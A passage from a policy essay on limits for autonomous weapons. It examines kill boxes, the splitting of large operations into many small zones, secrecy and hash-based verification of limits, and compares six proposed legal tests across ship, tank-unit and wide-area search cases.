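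The history of kill boxes only partly supports this prediction. In 2002 American planners labelled every grid square in the theatre of operations a kill box, and crews came to use the boxes for navigation and even refuelling. But under the new procedures, aircraft attacked only in boxes that were "open". After the invasion of Iraq, officers recommended using kill boxes only for attacks and adopting a grid with smaller divisions.

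Defenders can fairly argue that armies correct loose practices, but these corrections were meant to help forces work together without hitting each other. An army may be slower to shrink a zone when the people at risk are foreign civilians.

### Many small zones

Article 36 (2016) warns that a commander could approve a large operation based on its overall expected outcome even if some actions within it were unlawful. An army that instead divides the operation into small zones can find each one acceptable without ever considering the total.

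A 50-kilometre square holds 625 squares two kilometres on a side. Under the earlier assumptions for farmland, each small square carries about a 3% chance of a wrong strike in 15 minutes. With 24 of them active, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about even. With all 625 active, about 19 wrong strikes are expected, roughly as many as from the single large box over six hours. An army could also issue 24 consecutive 15-minute permissions for one square and search it for six hours without exceeding the time limit.

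Having separate, recent evidence for each zone matters more than the number of zones. If each of the 625 squares had been drawn around two tanks that scouts had just seen, the weapons would make about 1,000 correct strikes, and only about 2% of all strikes would be wrong. If the army had instead laid a grid over farmland with ten real targets in it, the weapons would make about eight correct strikes, and about 70% of all strikes would be wrong.

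Collecting that evidence would discourage the army from using a grid. If one officer needs ten minutes to check a square, 625 squares take more than 100 hours. The officer might instead approve batches of squares proposed by software. Roff and Moyes don't consider a person to be in control if they press a button in response to a computer's prompt without understanding the situation. They would also forbid a weapon to move from one attack to the next without a human order and a new legal judgment. If that rule applied to renewals, it would require a new judgment every 15 minutes. Adding up the expected harm from all the zones in a district each day would still be useful, because no single approval shows the total.

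### Limits that outsiders can't check

A limit reassures other people only if they can find out what it was. Roff and Moyes noted in 2016 that much of the information about autonomous weapons was secret or speculative. Article 36 (2015) complained that few states carried out legal reviews of new weapons, and that these reviews lacked transparency and a common standard. Human Rights Watch has asked the Department of Defense to make its reviews transparent, so far with little visible result.

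Even kill boxes are partly secret after decades of use. The current manual, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution. It was published by ALSA, the US military centre that writes such manuals for all the services. Fillman and DeFore, who worked there, left out exactly how commanders should draw a box on the airspace order because that information is controlled.

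Armies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who knew the zone and the hours could move out, fill the zone with decoys or wait. But these reasons apply mainly before and during the attack. Afterwards, an army could show investigators the boundary, the period and the target profile it had set.

Investigators would need to know that nobody had edited the file recording the limit after the strike. Before activation, the army could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If the file includes random digits, nobody can work out the zone from the code. When the army later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and compare it with the original. A match would prove what the limit was, though not that anyone had examined the area before drawing it.

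### Six tests, three cases

Article 36 (2015) lists four things that reduce a user's control: a longer time, a wider area, a broader target profile and more people or objects nearby that match it. Only two of these concern the limit's size, so a test that considers nothing else will miss a lot. Three cases show how the main proposals perform:

- **Ship.** A warship on the open sea lets its defences fire automatically at incoming missiles within 20 kilometres for 12 hours, with the crew watching.
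- **Tank unit.** Drones with no link hunt tanks for 15 minutes in a two-kilometre square of farmland, around a unit that scouts have just seen.
- **Wide search.** Drones with no link hunt army trucks for six hours in a 50-kilometre square of farmland.

Article 36's *Target profiles* discusses a ship's missile defence that stops firing automatically if an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. The paper suggests that people might be able to control such a system, because the setting is fairly controlled and protected objects are likely to appear in only a few, identifiable ways. It adds the condition that the navy must not treat the automatic stop as a reason to run the system continuously or with less oversight. A good test should therefore accept the ship, perhaps with conditions, and reject the wide search. Reasonable people are most likely to disagree about the tank unit.

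| Test | Ship | Tank unit | Wide search | How an army could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 km² and 30 minutes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Cover a large area with small zones |
| One identifiable attack | Passes, if the crew renew the order between salvos | Passes | Fails | Define the attack broadly |
| Zone recently observed | Passes | Passes | Fails | Count poor or unexamined pictures |
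| No civilians present | Passes away from shipping and air routes | Depends on the farms | Fails | Declare the area evacuated |
| Targets military by nature | Passes | Passes | Fails if the profile also matches civilian trucks | Count only the intended targets, not everything the profile matches |
| At most two engagements per weapon | Fails | Passes | Passes, if each drone has one warhead | Send more drones |

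An inspector can easily check a numerical cap, but the cap may not separate safe cases from dangerous ones. The ship's zone covers about 1,260 square kilometres for 12 hours, and the wide search covers 2,500 for six. Multiplying area by time gives about 15,000 for both, so a cap on that product can't separate the safest case from the most dangerous. A cap of 2,000 square kilometres on area alone would allow the ship's zone and rule out the wide search, but it would also allow a 40-kilometre square of farmland.

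**Single attack.** A particular tank unit in one small place is a plausible single objective, but any army truck that appears in a district is not. The ship is harder to classify. Missiles that arrive together might belong to one attack, but those that arrive eight hours later probably don't, and the crew on board can give a new order between salvos. The test is weak because "attack" has no agreed boundaries. A commander could describe the wide search as one attack on the enemy's supply system, and whether that description held up legally would depend on how strictly lawyers read the term.

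Article 36 asks for the weapon's search to happen close enough in time to the human judgment that the judgment is still relevant. The age of the information is therefore best measured at the last possible strike, because a weapon with no link receives no updates from headquarters after activation. If the scouts' pictures of the tank unit are five minutes old when the drones start a 15-minute search, they are 20 minutes old by the last possible strike.

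For the wide search, 25 drones that each photograph 100 square kilometres an hour would take an hour to cover the square. The oldest picture would be an hour old at activation and seven hours old at the end. A maximum age of 30 minutes would reject the wide search but accept the tank unit and the ship, whose radar keeps updating. This test separates the cases best of the six, but it needs a rule about quality, because an army could photograph the whole square without anyone examining the pictures, and no overhead picture shows who is inside a house.

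Requiring that the zone contain no civilians gives the most protection, but this test might reject the tank unit because of a single inhabited farm. It does not limit size directly, since an empty desert would pass however large the zone was. Article 36 warns that the test can put the burden on civilians to stay away. An army might drop leaflets, declare the district empty and treat anyone who remained as hostile. Fences and guards are better evidence that an area is empty than a declaration is, but the fences may decay and the guards may have to flee.

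**Military by nature.** Under this test, the weapon may target only objects that are military by nature. Army trucks qualify, as tanks do, but a target profile for army trucks will probably match some civilian trucks too. The wide search therefore fails only if the test covers everything the profile matches, rather than just what the commander hopes to hit. If the army changed the profile to tanks, the search would pass with the same square and the same six hours, so the test limits what the weapon can target but not how large an area it searches or for how long.

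*Target profiles* quotes a legal commentary on BONUS and SMArt 155, two existing munitions that search for heat and shapes associated with armoured vehicles. The munitions don't determine whether an object is military, and the commentary found no known analysis of how often civilian objects match these patterns. It concluded that an attack with them is more likely to be lawful in a desert full of military vehicles than in a populated area where military and civilian vehicles mix.

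Article 36 concedes that numerical limits on strikes are perhaps inevitably arbitrary. A cap of two strikes could leave the ship defenceless against a third missile, while a drone with one warhead would automatically meet the cap on the wide search. For reusable weapons, a cap is still a useful addition to a test based on information.

### One number for sea, desert and city

The numerical cap fails partly because places differ so much. The earlier model can show this in reverse, by fixing the risk and working out the zone. With the same assumed numbers of look-alikes, and a weapon that strikes one in 100 of those it meets, these squares all carry a 3% chance of a wrong strike in 15 minutes:

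| Place | Side of the square |
|---|---|
| Open sea | 38 km |
| Desert | 17 km |
| Farmland | 2 km |
| City | 15 m |

A square 15 metres on a side is smaller than many buildings, and fragments from most warheads would fly well beyond it, so in practice no zone in the city would meet the standard. A uniform treaty limit of two kilometres would forbid a much larger search at sea that was no riskier than the farmland search. It would also permit a city search that led to an average of 12 wrong strikes in 15 minutes, if the weapons had enough ammunition.

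Article 36 accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land, so critics and defenders agree that one number can't suit every place. Defenders conclude that commanders should choose the size of the area. An alternative is to set a different maximum for each kind of place, based on local traffic counts and tested error rates, and to require senior approval for any larger area. No zone would be permitted in cities.

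Such a scheme would give commanders a reason to misclassify the ground. If a commander classified farmland as desert and used the 17-kilometre square there, the chance of a wrong strike in 15 minutes would rise from 3% to about 78%. The decision about which maximum applies should therefore be made by someone other than the commander who wants the zone.
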